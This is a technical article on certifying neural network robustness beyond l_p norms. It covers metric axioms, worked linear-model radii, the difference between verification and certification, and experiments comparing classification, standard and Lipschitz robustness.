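# Neural network robustness beyond l_p norms: certification with arbitrary distance functions

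## Robustness, norms and certificates

A neural network is robust at an input if small changes to that input leave its decision unchanged. Certifying robustness means proving this for every change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has tried. Both ideas need a measure of the size of a change, and most of the literature uses an l_p norm, one of a family of formulas for the length of a vector. These norms suit faint shifts in pixel brightness, but they are much less suitable for other harmless changes, such as a recording that runs slightly slow, a photograph turned by three degrees, or a sentence in which a synonym replaces one word. Such cases need a different distance, and both the definition of robustness and the methods of proof then have to be re-examined.

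### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations that together compute a function f from R^n to R^m, which takes n real numbers as input and returns m. For a greyscale image, n is the number of pixels and each input x_i is a pixel's brightness, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks end in a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 but keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Scores change continuously with the input, so the predicted class can only change where the margin is zero. These points form the decision boundary.

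In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers can have decision boundaries very close to ordinary photographs, where one would expect a good classifier to have none. Given an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r, in l_2 length, that made the network assign x + r to that class while keeping every pixel in range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network and every sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

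Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes tailored to the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Norms, metrics and distance functions

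Three notions of increasing strictness are in play. A distance function d assigns to any two inputs a number d(x, x') ≥ 0, with d(x, x) = 0, and nothing more. A metric is a distance function that also satisfies three axioms:

- d(x, x') = 0 only if x = x';
- d(x, x') = d(x', x), which is symmetry;
- d(x, x'') ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', x''), the triangle inequality.

A norm assigns a length to each vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it satisfies ||u + v|| ≤ ||u|| + ||v||, and multiplying a vector by a scalar a multiplies its norm by |a|. Every norm induces a metric, in which the distance between x and x' is ||x − x'||.

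Not every distance function is a metric, and not every metric comes from a norm. The Hamming distance, which counts the coordinates in which two inputs differ, is a metric, but no norm induces it because doubling a change leaves the count the same instead of doubling it. Researchers often call this count "l_0" and list it with the l_p norms anyway. The squared Euclidean distance is a distance function but not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, it gives 4 from 0 to 2, but only 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2.

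The l_p norm of a perturbation vector v is (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l_2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l_∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The triangle inequality fails for p < 1. For example, when p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum has length 4.

The ball of radius ε around x is the set of inputs within distance ε of x. In the plane, the l_1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes through x, the l_2 ball is a disc, and the l_∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. For the same radius, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc lies inside the square, and all three touch at the diamond's corners.

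The differences between norms become very large in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is an invisible change of size 0.004 in l_∞, 0.22 in l_2 and 12 in l_1. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms. The invisible shift is therefore about 12 times as large as the single-number change in l_1, but only 1/255 as large in l_∞.

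### Local robustness and the maximal safe radius

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the usual definition. A network f is locally robust at an input x with true label y, for a bound ε, if

```
for every x' with ||x' − x||_p ≤ ε,
the highest-scoring class at x' is y.
```

A point in the ball that the network classifies differently from x is an adversarial example. The maximal safe radius of x is the largest ε for which the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball.

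The first definition refers to the true label, and the second to the network's prediction at x. A network that misclassifies x therefore fails the first definition at every ε, even ε = 0, but can still have a large safe radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves a prediction is stable near x, even if the prediction is confidently wrong. To give a model a single score, they count the inputs it classifies both correctly and robustly.

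Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the maximum safe radius as the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, so every point strictly within that radius is safe. Two classes tie on the decision boundary, so whether a point there counts as safe depends on how the program breaks ties.

### One model, three radii

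For a linear model all of this comes out by hand. Take two inputs and two classes, and let the first class's score exceed the second's by

```
g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 − 1.
```

The model predicts the first class where g is positive, and the decision boundary is the line 2x_1 + x_2 = 1. At the input (1, 1) the margin is g = 2.

A change δ = (δ_1, δ_2) alters g by 2δ_1 + δ_2. In l_∞, a change of size ε can move each coordinate by ε independently, so the worst change is (−ε, −ε), which reduces the margin by 3ε. In l_1, the absolute changes in the two coordinates can sum to at most ε. The worst change is (−ε, 0), because the first coordinate has the larger weight, and it reduces the margin by 2ε. In l_2, the worst change goes directly toward the line, opposite to the weight vector (2, 1), and reduces the margin by √5·ε. Setting each reduction equal to 2 and solving for ε gives the exact radius in that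 norm.

| Distance | Worst change of size ε | Margin lost | Exact radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | (−ε, −ε) | 3ε | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| l_2 | −ε(2, 1)/√5 | √5·ε | 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 | (1/5, 3/5) |
| l_1 | (−ε, 0) | 2ε | 1 | (0, 1) |

The numbers 3, √5 and 2 are themselves norms of the weight vector w = (2, 1): its l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norm, in that order. This holds in general. Hölder's inequality bounds the change in a linear score by the l_p norm of δ times the l_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (with 1 and ∞ as partners), and some δ always attains the bound. The l_q norm is the dual norm of l_p. So, for a positive margin,

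```
smallest margin in the ball = g(x) − ε·||w||_q
exact radius                = g(x) / ||w||_q
```

*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gives an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. The resulting distance is the absolute value of the linear classifier's score divided by the dual norm of its weights. *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels* (Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía, 2020) uses this distance to build classifiers with wide margins. The l_∞ case also appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shows that training a logistic regression on worst-case l_∞ perturbations of size ε amounts to subtracting ε times the l_1 norm of the weights from the margin.

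The same model therefore has three different radii at the same input, so a radius is meaningful only for a stated distance. The claim "robust at ε = 0.8" is true for l_1 and l_2 but false for l_∞, since the point (0.2, 0.2) has margin −0.4. The choice of distance can also change which of two models is more robust. Suppose a second model has margin 2.5x_1 − 0.5, which is also 2 at (1, 1). Its weight vector (2.5, 0) has the same length in every l_p norm, so its radius is 0.8 in all three distances. The second model is more robust than the first in l_∞ but less robust in l_1 and l_2.

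Trained networks behave similarly. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), a network defended against l_∞ changes can be weaker against l_0 changes than an undefended one.

### Verifying a radius and computing one

Deep networks have no such closed formula, so people write programs that search for a proof. Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification. Verification takes a network, an input and ε, and either proves robustness at that ε or returns "unknown". Certification takes only the network and the input, and must return a radius, not necessarily the largest, within which the prediction provably cannot change.

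A verifier that is always correct can do the second task by bisection. On the linear model in l_∞, it would reject ε = 1, accept 0.5, reject 0.75 and accept 0.625. These four calls narrow the range to between 0.625 and 0.75, which contains the true value of 2/3, and each further call halves the range.

A verifier is sound if every network it passes as robust is robust. It is complete if it also settles every case, producing a counterexample whenever robustness fails. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) equate soundness with having no missed violations and completeness with having no false alarms. Soundness makes the result a proof, so developers rarely give it up on purpose.

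Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and are the most common kind in this literature. In the worst case, the known methods take time exponential in the size of the network. Most recent tools are therefore sound but incomplete. They replace the exact problem with a simpler, conservative one, for instance by bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds on every unit, layer by layer.

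The linear model gives an example of a false alarm. Suppose a tool handles only squares, and we want to certify the l_2 disc of radius 0.8. The tool checks the smallest square that contains the disc, finds a margin of −0.4 at a corner outside the disc, and returns "unknown". The model is in fact robust on the disc, because 0.8 is below the l_2 radius limit of 0.894.

The distance to any known adversarial example is an upper bound on the safe radius, and any certificate gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives no bound. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three stronger attacks, one each for l_0, l_2 and l_∞, and all three succeeded on every image tested. Computing the maximal safe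 radius exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so Wu and colleagues use two searches, one that looks for close adversarial examples to lower the upper bound and another that raises the lower bound.

### Why images got l_p balls

The best argument for l_∞ comes from how cameras store pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel changes by more than that, the two images carry the same information at the sensor's precision, and a classifier should not treat them differently. This argument justifies l_∞ only for very small ε.

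The other reasons for using l_p norms are mostly convenience. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that l_p norms are easy to evaluate and can be used without knowledge of the task. Projecting a point back into an l_p ball, which attack algorithms do at every step, also takes little computation. Verification tools adopted the same norms. Of the 39 verification works that Meng and colleagues tabulate, 27 support l_∞, and 21 of those support only that norm.

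Habit was also a large part of why researchers used pixel norms. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

Sen and colleagues then tested whether l_p norms match human perception. Participants strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until they could just notice it, and 42 of them passed the attention checks. In a picture of a cat, one change altered 288 red values scattered at random, and another altered the same number around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size in every l_p norm, so if any of these norms matched perception, people should have noticed both at the same step. The median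 was step 62 for the scattered change and step 37 for the one around the eyes. The study used only three photographs, but one clear mismatch is enough to refute a rule meant to hold for all images.

An l_∞ ball can also contain images with different correct labels. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip with several changes of equal l_∞ size. Noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation leave it a rose hip, while a fourth change turns it into a picture of something else. Any ball large enough to include the blurred image also includes the fourth, so robustness over that ball would require a classifier to label the fourth image incorrectly. No choice of ε can include the blurred image and exclude the fourth, because ε changes only the ball's size and separating them requires a different shape.

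A different distance could solve this problem, but only if it is well chosen. Sen and colleagues also tried earth mover's distance (the work needed to move brightness around until one image becomes the other), a standard index of structural similarity, and distances between a deep network's internal representations. None of these matched their participants' perception well either, and the pixel 3-norm came closest of everything they measured.

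## What changes when the norm becomes a distance function

The definition of local robustness uses the norm only to determine which inputs count as close to x. Any distance function d can do this, so the definition extends directly to inputs of any kind. Difficulties arise in arguments that rely on properties of norms, and they affect some kinds of robustness more than others.

### Three definitions

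Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, examined the main methods for training robust networks and worked out which logical property each one aims for. Let f(x) be the network's vector of scores, d a distance between inputs and D a distance between score vectors. At an input x with class y, the three main properties require the following of every input x':

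```
classification robustness (radius ε):
  d(x, x') ≤ ε  implies  the highest-scoring class at x' is y

standard robustness (radius ε, tolerance δ):
  d(x, x') ≤ ε  implies  D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ δ

Lipschitz robustness (radius ε, constant L):
  d(x, x') ≤ ε  implies  D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L·d(x, x')
```

Classification robustness applies only to networks that output classes, and it requires no distance between outputs. Standard and Lipschitz robustness also make sense for a network that outputs a steering angle. Standard robustness allows the output to change by up to δ anywhere in the ball, even right next to x. Under Lipschitz robustness, the allowed change shrinks to zero as x' approaches x.

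When the linear model's output is the margin g and D is the absolute difference, an l_∞ change of size t from the input (1, 1) moves g by at most 3t, so the model is Lipschitz robust at that input with L = 3 at every radius. At ε = 1 it is also standard robust with δ = 3, but it is not classification robust, because the exact l_∞ radius is 2/3.

Casadio and colleagues list a fourth property, strong classification robustness, which requires the probability of the true class to stay above a threshold such as 0.52. Any threshold of at least 0.5 implies classification robustness, since the probabilities sum to 1. The threshold also provides a useful gradient for training by gradient descent, which the condition "the highest-scoring class is y" does not.

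### How general the published definitions are

Casadio and colleagues let the engineer choose d, along with ε and a way of sampling perturbed inputs. In practice, d is still often a norm. For example, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) defines standard robustness with l_∞ for both the input and output distances.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) states the same three properties for any metric but uses a single d for both inputs and outputs. This works for l_p norms, which exist in every dimension, but not for a network that maps text to scores, where the input distance might count edits. Wurm also distinguishes classification robustness for a class named in advance from a version that holds if any one class wins throughout the ball.

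Brau and colleagues define robustness on an arbitrary metric space, so inputs need not be vectors. Their Lipschitz condition covers all pairs of inputs, including pairs that do not contain x. They point out that a non-constant classifier cannot be Lipschitz because its label jumps at the decision boundary, so only its score function can be. This argument assumes that inputs vary continuously. If the inputs are texts, the distances between them are whole numbers, and any two different labels are at distance 1, then every classifier is Lipschitz with constant 1.

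The most permissive formulation comes from Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They define a successful attack, and a network is robust at x if no attack succeeds. The attacker must find an input x* that meets three constraints:

- x* belongs to a set of admissible inputs;
- a quantitative function μ(x, x*) satisfies a bound α;
- the network's behaviour changes by at least a set amount β.

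The function μ may be a distance, a risk or a divergence. It must be non-negative, but μ(x, x) need not be zero. Dreossi and colleagues fit many published attacks into this scheme. In one, μ is the expected distance between two images after a random transformation, such as a rotation. In another, a renderer turns a description of a scene into a picture, and μ compares the descriptions. Two pictures can then be close even if most of their pixels differ, for example because the camera has moved slightly.

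| Formulation | Input distance | Output distance | Inputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casadio and colleagues | any metric | any suitable distance function | x with its neighbours |
| Wurm | any metric | the same metric | x with its neighbours; all close pairs in the global versions |
| Brau and colleagues | any metric | any metric, for the Lipschitz condition | x with its neighbours for robustness; all pairs for the Lipschitz condition |
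| Dreossi and colleagues | any non-negative function | any constraint on behaviour | x with its neighbours |

The last column matters most for Lipschitz robustness. At a single input, this property compares that input with each neighbour, but not the neighbours with each other. Wurm's example is the function that equals x at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. At the input 0 it is Lipschitz robust with L = 1 for every ε, because its absolute value never exceeds |x|, yet it is discontinuous everywhere else. A ReLU network cannot compute this function, but it can compute an arbitrarily steep zigzag that stays between −|x| and |x|.

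Global versions require the property at every input. Wurm notes that for classification robustness, this would require a strip of width ε between any two classes, in which both classes tie, so the global version is close to useless. Global standard and Lipschitz robustness are reasonable requirements, but they need different tools. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that local robustness concerns which outputs a network can reach, while global robustness relates two runs of the network. In the local case, one input is fixed, so its output is a known constant.

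Wurm also states that global Lipschitz robustness is the same as ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever the value of ε. This is true for a norm, because the straight line from x to x' can be divided into steps shorter than ε, and the bounds for the steps add up to L times the whole distance. But it is false for some metrics. If any two different inputs are at distance 1, a ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so every function is globally Lipschitz robust at that radius, even with L = 0.

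### What each axiom buys

The condition d(x, x) = 0 puts every input in its own ball. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) do not assume this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They let an attacker replace x with any member of a set U(x) and require only that the set is not empty, so it may exclude x. When it does, a classifier can be robust at x and still misclassify x.

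The VC dimension of a collection of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. Montasser and colleagues prove that if this dimension is finite, a learner can find a robust classifier from a finite sample, for any choice of the sets U(x). They also prove that the learner may have to return a classifier from outside the collection, even when the sets U(x) are balls of a metric.

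Some distance functions also violate the axiom that only identical inputs have distance zero. Brau and colleagues rely on this axiom when they remark that every classifier is 0-robust at every point. Suppose d ignores uniform changes in brightness by shifting all pixels of x' by the constant that brings it closest to x in l_∞, then measuring the remaining distance. The inputs (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2) are then at distance zero. The linear model gives them margins of 2 and −0.4, so it is not robust at (1, 1) even for radius 0. To be robust under this d, a linear model needs weights that sum to zero, so that overall brightness doesn't affect its output. Dynamic time warping, which stretches one recording to fit another before comparing them, also puts some different recordings at distance zero.

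A distance that is zero along some directions makes invariance to changes in those directions part of the definition of robustness. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) calculated the effect on linear classifiers, which have VC dimension n + 1 on inputs with n coordinates. The corresponding adversarial VC dimension is also n + 1 when the attacker is limited to an l_p ball. It falls by one for each independent direction in which the attacker can move without limit, because a robust linear classifier has to ignore that direction.

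Whether d is symmetric matters when perturbations can go in only one direction. Suppose dirt on a lens can only darken an image, and let d(x, x') be the largest drop in any pixel, or ∞ if some pixel gets brighter. The input (1, 1) keeps its radius of 2/3. The input (0.2, 0.2), which the linear model assigns to the second class, has an infinite radius because darkening only lowers g further. But (0.2, 0.2) may be a darkened copy of (1, 1), which belongs to the first class.

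There are thus two guarantees, one covering everything that x could turn into and the other covering everything that x could have come from. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) writes the first set as U(x) and the second as U⁻¹(x), and notes that they are equal when U is symmetric. A deployed network receives its input after any tampering, so its operator usually wants the second guarantee. With a one-way distance, such as one that allows words to be deleted but not inserted, a certificate for the first guarantee does not provide the second.

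A Lipschitz bound over all pairs of inputs avoids this problem if D is symmetric, because the bound must hold for both (x, x') and (x', x). The smaller of the two distances therefore limits how far the output can move.

The triangle inequality extends a certificate to neighbouring inputs. Suppose a classifier is robust at x with radius r, and y is an input with d(x, y) ≤ r. Then the classifier is robust at y with radius r − d(x, y). To prove it, take any z with d(y, z) ≤ r − d(x, y). The triangle inequality gives

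```
d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ r
```

so z has the same class as x, and so does y.

The squared Euclidean distance shows what goes wrong without this axiom. Suppose a classifier on the real line changes class at 1.5. At the input 0 it is robust with radius 2, because inputs within squared distance 2 of 0 lie between about −1.41 and 1.41. The input 1 is at squared distance 1 from 0, so the formula would give it a radius of 2 − 1 = 1. But the input 2 is at squared distance 1 from the input 1 and lies on the other side of the boundary.

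If two inputs have different correct classes and their balls of radius γ share a point, no classifier can be correct throughout both balls. In a metric space, symmetry and the triangle inequality imply that such inputs are at most 2γ apart. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* states that the inputs whose balls meet the ball of x are exactly those within 2γ of x. This is correct for l_p norms, because the midpoint of two inputs at most 2γ apart lies in both balls. In a metric space without midpoints, inputs at most 2γ apart may have balls that don't meet. For example, if all distinct inputs are at distance 1 and γ = 1/2, no two balls meet, although the ball of radius 2γ around any input contains every input.

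Some methods need more than the metric axioms. Wu and colleagues write that their results hold for any distance metric and can be adapted to structural similarity, but they exclude the Hamming distance, which is a metric. This is probably because they replace the continuous input space with a fine grid. A finer grid brings every input closer to some grid point in an l_p norm, but an input that differs from every grid point in all coordinates stays at the maximum Hamming distance from the grid, however fine it is.

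The balls of a norm have the same shape around every input and at every size. A metric may lack either property, and the dual-norm formula for the exact radius of a linear model depends on both.

### Any neighbourhoods can be written as a distance

Let a rule assign to each input x a set S(x) of inputs that should receive the same class as x, with x itself in S(x). The sets can be as irregular as one likes. Define

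```
d_S(x, x') = 0   if x' is in S(x)
d_S(x, x') = ∞   otherwise
```

If infinite values are allowed, d_S is a distance function because d_S(x, x) = 0. The ball around x is S(x) at every finite radius, so classification robustness under d_S means that the class is constant on S(x). To avoid infinite values, one can replace ∞ with 1 and use radii below 1.

Under this coding, symmetry holds if x' is in S(x) exactly when x is in S(x'). The triangle inequality holds if, whenever y is in S(x) and z is in S(y), z is also in S(x). Many natural neighbourhoods fail the triangle inequality. For example, if S(x) contains the rotations of a photograph x by up to three degrees, two such rotations can add up to six degrees, which is outside S(x). A distance that measures the angle of rotation satisfies the inequality, so a graded distance is often useful even when only one neighbourhood is of interest.

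Any distance function d gives each input a family of balls, one for each radius, and each ball contains those of smaller radius. Cullina and colleagues describe this as an ordered family of adversaries of varying strength. Whether a network is classification robust at radius ε depends on d only through the ball of radius ε, so for this property a distance function amounts to a nested family of sets. Such a family also defines a distance, where d(x, x') is the smallest radius whose set around x contains x', provided a smallest one exists.

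*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) replaces balls with boxes that have separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate. A box around x is one possible S(x), so the coding covers it. The framework also allows properties that do not refer to a central input. For example, in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dangerously close. It may give any of the four other pieces of advice and switch between them within the region. No choice of d turns this requirement into classification robustness, because classification robustness would forbid the switching.

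Standard robustness also depends on d only through its balls, whereas Lipschitz robustness has the value of d in its conclusion. Under d_S, the right-hand side L·d_S(x, x') is zero for every x' in S(x), whatever L is. If only identical score vectors are at distance zero, every score must then be constant on S(x), which is a far stronger requirement than keeping the class constant.

### Rescaling a distance

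The same difference appears when a distance is rescaled. Let φ be a strictly increasing function on the non-negative numbers with φ(0) = 0, such as the square or the square root, and let d'(x, x') = φ(d(x, x')). Then d'(x, x') ≤ φ(ε) exactly when d(x, x') ≤ ε, so the ball of radius φ(ε) under d' is the ball of radius ε under d. A network is therefore classification robust at φ(ε) under d' exactly when it is classification robust at ε under d. The same holds for standard robustness if δ is unchanged.

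At any one input, rescaling therefore cannot change which of two networks has the larger radius, but it can change which has the larger average radius. Suppose network A has radii 0.01 and 0.81 on two test inputs, and network B has 0.36 on both. A has the larger mean, 0.41 against 0.36. After a square-root rescaling, A's radii are 0.1 and 0.9 and B's are both 0.6, so B has the larger mean, 0.6 against 0.5. Rescaling cannot reverse a comparison based on the share of test inputs certified at a given neighbourhood size.

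Lipschitz robustness depends on the scale of the distance. The linear example satisfies it with L = 3 under the l_∞ distance. Under the squared l_∞ distance, it would need 3t ≤ L·t² for every small t, which fails for any L once t < 3/L. A real-valued function that is Lipschitz with respect to a squared norm over all pairs of inputs must be constant. Taking the square root of the distance instead makes the condition easier to meet at short range. Brau and colleagues recount that Rudolf Lipschitz's 1864 inequality had the form |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M|x − y|^α. This is a Lipschitz condition for a rescaled distance, and the modern condition is the case α = 1.

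Anyone who replaces a norm with another distance must justify that distance's numerical values before the Lipschitz constant L means anything. Casadio and colleagues raise this problem even for ordinary images. They argue that pixel distance and distance between output probabilities are each meaningful, but that it is hard to interpret a requirement that the second be at most twice the first. They consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of their robustness properties but the least interpretable.

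### From Lipschitz to standard robustness

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness at the same radius with δ = εL. The proof takes one line and uses no axiom. For every x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε,

```
D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L·d(x, x') ≤ L·ε.
```

Conversely, standard robustness with bound δ does not imply Lipschitz robustness with L = δ/ε. Let f(x) = min(1000|x|, 1), which a small ReLU network can compute. Within ε = 1 of the input 0, the output changes by at most 1, so f is standard robust there with δ = 1. But f rises with slope 1000 close to 0, so Lipschitz robustness requires L ≥ 1000, although δ/ε is only 1.

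Casadio and colleagues go further and state that some standard-robust models are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This holds for functions such as √|x| at 0, but not for ReLU networks with l_p distances, which always have a finite Lipschitz constant. For these networks, ε and δ give no information about how large L must be.

### The Marabou experiment

Casadio and colleagues tested how the properties relate on two image datasets with ten classes each, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a reduced version of GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each dataset they trained a baseline network on the labels alone and three more networks, each with an added penalty for violating one of the properties. Every network had 30 hidden units, few enough for Marabou, a sound and complete verifier. Both distances were l_∞, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of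 200 images from the test sets on which each property held.

| Dataset and property checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
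| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for Lipschitz robustness produced more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did, with 100% versus 65.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 97% versus 24% on GTSRB. Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property, to verify standard robustness. In networks with 100 hidden units, Lipschitz training changed test accuracy only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.4% to 93.1% on GTSRB.

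The implication proved above does not explain these figures, because no network satisfied the Lipschitz property on any image. The standard test was also much looser than the Lipschitz one. Lipschitz robustness with ε = 0.1 and L = 10 implies standard robustness with δ = 1, but the experiment checked δ = 10. An output that moves by 10 over a distance of 0.1 has an average slope of 100, so a network whose steepest slope near an image is between 10 and 100 can pass the standard test and fail the Lipschitz one.

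Standard robustness of 100% also coincided with classification robustness on only 34% of the Fashion-MNIST images. With δ = 10 in l_∞, the top score can fall by 10 while another rises by 10, so the two properties agree only where δ is small enough relative to the margin.

The zeros may be partly due to the verifier's limits. Casadio and colleagues report that no network satisfied the Lipschitz property, but they also conclude that checking such properties is not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou. The property is hard to check because x' appears on both sides of the inequality, once as an input to the network and once in the distance. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Vehicle* that verifiers based on interval arithmetic or abstract interpretation, which carry whole regions of inputs through the network, cannot handle inequalities that mix input and output variables. Standard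 robustness avoids this difficulty because its bound δ is a fixed number.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through a network layer by layer to compute a certified upper bound on its Lipschitz constant over a given input region. If that bound is at most L in the chosen norms, Lipschitz robustness follows without a query that mixes inputs and outputs. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers are designed to have known Lipschitz constants, so the networks satisfy a Lipschitz bound before any verifier runs. The row of zeros covers only small networks trained with a penalty and checked by one solver in 2021, so it does not show that the property is unattainable.

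## When the two definitions coincide

The claim that robustness under a general distance agrees with robustness under a norm can mean three different things:

- If the distance is ||x − x'|| for some norm, the general definition becomes the norm definition for that norm.
- If each input is a single real number, all norms are multiples of one another, and all l_p norms are identical.
- If inputs have several coordinates, the norms differ, but a network that is robust in some ball of one norm is also robust in some ball of any other.

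All three statements are true of norms, but a metric that does not come from a norm can behave differently, even on the real line.

### Using a norm as the distance

The two definitions coincide when d(x, x') = ||x − x'||, because the condition d(x, x') ≤ ε then becomes ||x − x'|| ≤ ε and nothing else in the definition changes. Brau and colleagues start from a general metric and then turn to l_p norms, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) starts from the l_p version. The substitution gives the definition for the chosen norm only, and does not make robustness in l_2 equivalent to robustness in l_∞.

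Notation can make a general metric look like a norm. Casadio and colleagues write |x − x̂| for a metric they leave unspecified, and *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the double bars of a norm for "the norm or distance metric". Both notations suggest that the distance depends only on the difference between two inputs. This is true of norms but not of metrics in general, which can also be defined on inputs that cannot be subtracted, such as sentences.

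Conversely, a distance that is not a norm metric can still have the same balls as one. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses squared Euclidean distance and describes the l_2 ball of radius r as the points at squared distance below r². This rescaling, described earlier, leaves classification robustness unchanged.

### Inputs with one coordinate

On the real line, a norm has almost no freedom. Any number x is x times 1, so the scaling property gives

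```
||x|| = ||x·1|| = |x|·||1|| = c|x|,   where c = ||1|| > 0.
```

In one dimension, every norm has the form c|x| for some constant c > 0, so the ball of radius ε around x is the interval from x − ε/c to x + ε/c. For every l_p norm, c is 1 because (|x|^p)^(1/p) = |x|. A controller that reads a single temperature therefore has the same robustness radius for every p.

Changing c in the norm only changes the unit of measurement. For example, measuring a temperature change in degrees Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies every radius by 1.8, which leaves comparisons between radii unchanged.

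The same argument applies to outputs. If a network returns only a steering angle, all l_p norms give the same output distance D, so standard and Lipschitz robustness depend on p only through the input distance.

### Inputs with several coordinates

With two or more coordinates, the l_p norms differ, but each bounds the others. For 1 ≤ p ≤ q and any vector v with n coordinates,

```
||v||_q ≤ ||v||_p ≤ n^(1/p − 1/q)·||v||_q,   where 1/∞ counts as 0.
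```

Neither constant can be improved, because each inequality becomes an equality for some change. A change to a single coordinate has the same length in every l_p norm, which gives equality on the left, and a change of equal size in every coordinate gives equality on the right.

MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784 and √n = 28. The l_∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the l_2 ball of radius 0.1, but the smallest l_2 ball that contains it has radius 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. The smaller l_2 ball fills about 10^−889 of the volume of the l_∞ ball. The larger one includes images in which seven pixels have gone from black to white, since √7 is about 2.65, whereas the l_∞ ball allows no pixel to change by more than 0.1.

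The inequalities convert a certificate in one norm into a certificate in another. For n = 784, a certified radius r gives the following radii:

| Certificate of radius r in | Radius in l_1 | Radius in l_2 | Radius in l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | r | r/28 | r/784 |
| l_2 | r | r | r/28 |
| l_∞ | r | r | r |

Two linear models show how much these conversions can lose. Both have margin 2.8 at some input. The first has weight 1 on each of the 784 pixels, and the second has weight 28 on one pixel and 0 on the rest. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the weights, as before, gives the exact radii:

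| Model | l_1 radius | l_2 radius | l_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on every pixel | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0036 |
| Weight 28 on one pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models have an l_2 radius of 0.1, so that radius alone doesn't distinguish them. The second is 28 times as robust as the first in l_∞ but only 1/28 as robust in l_1.

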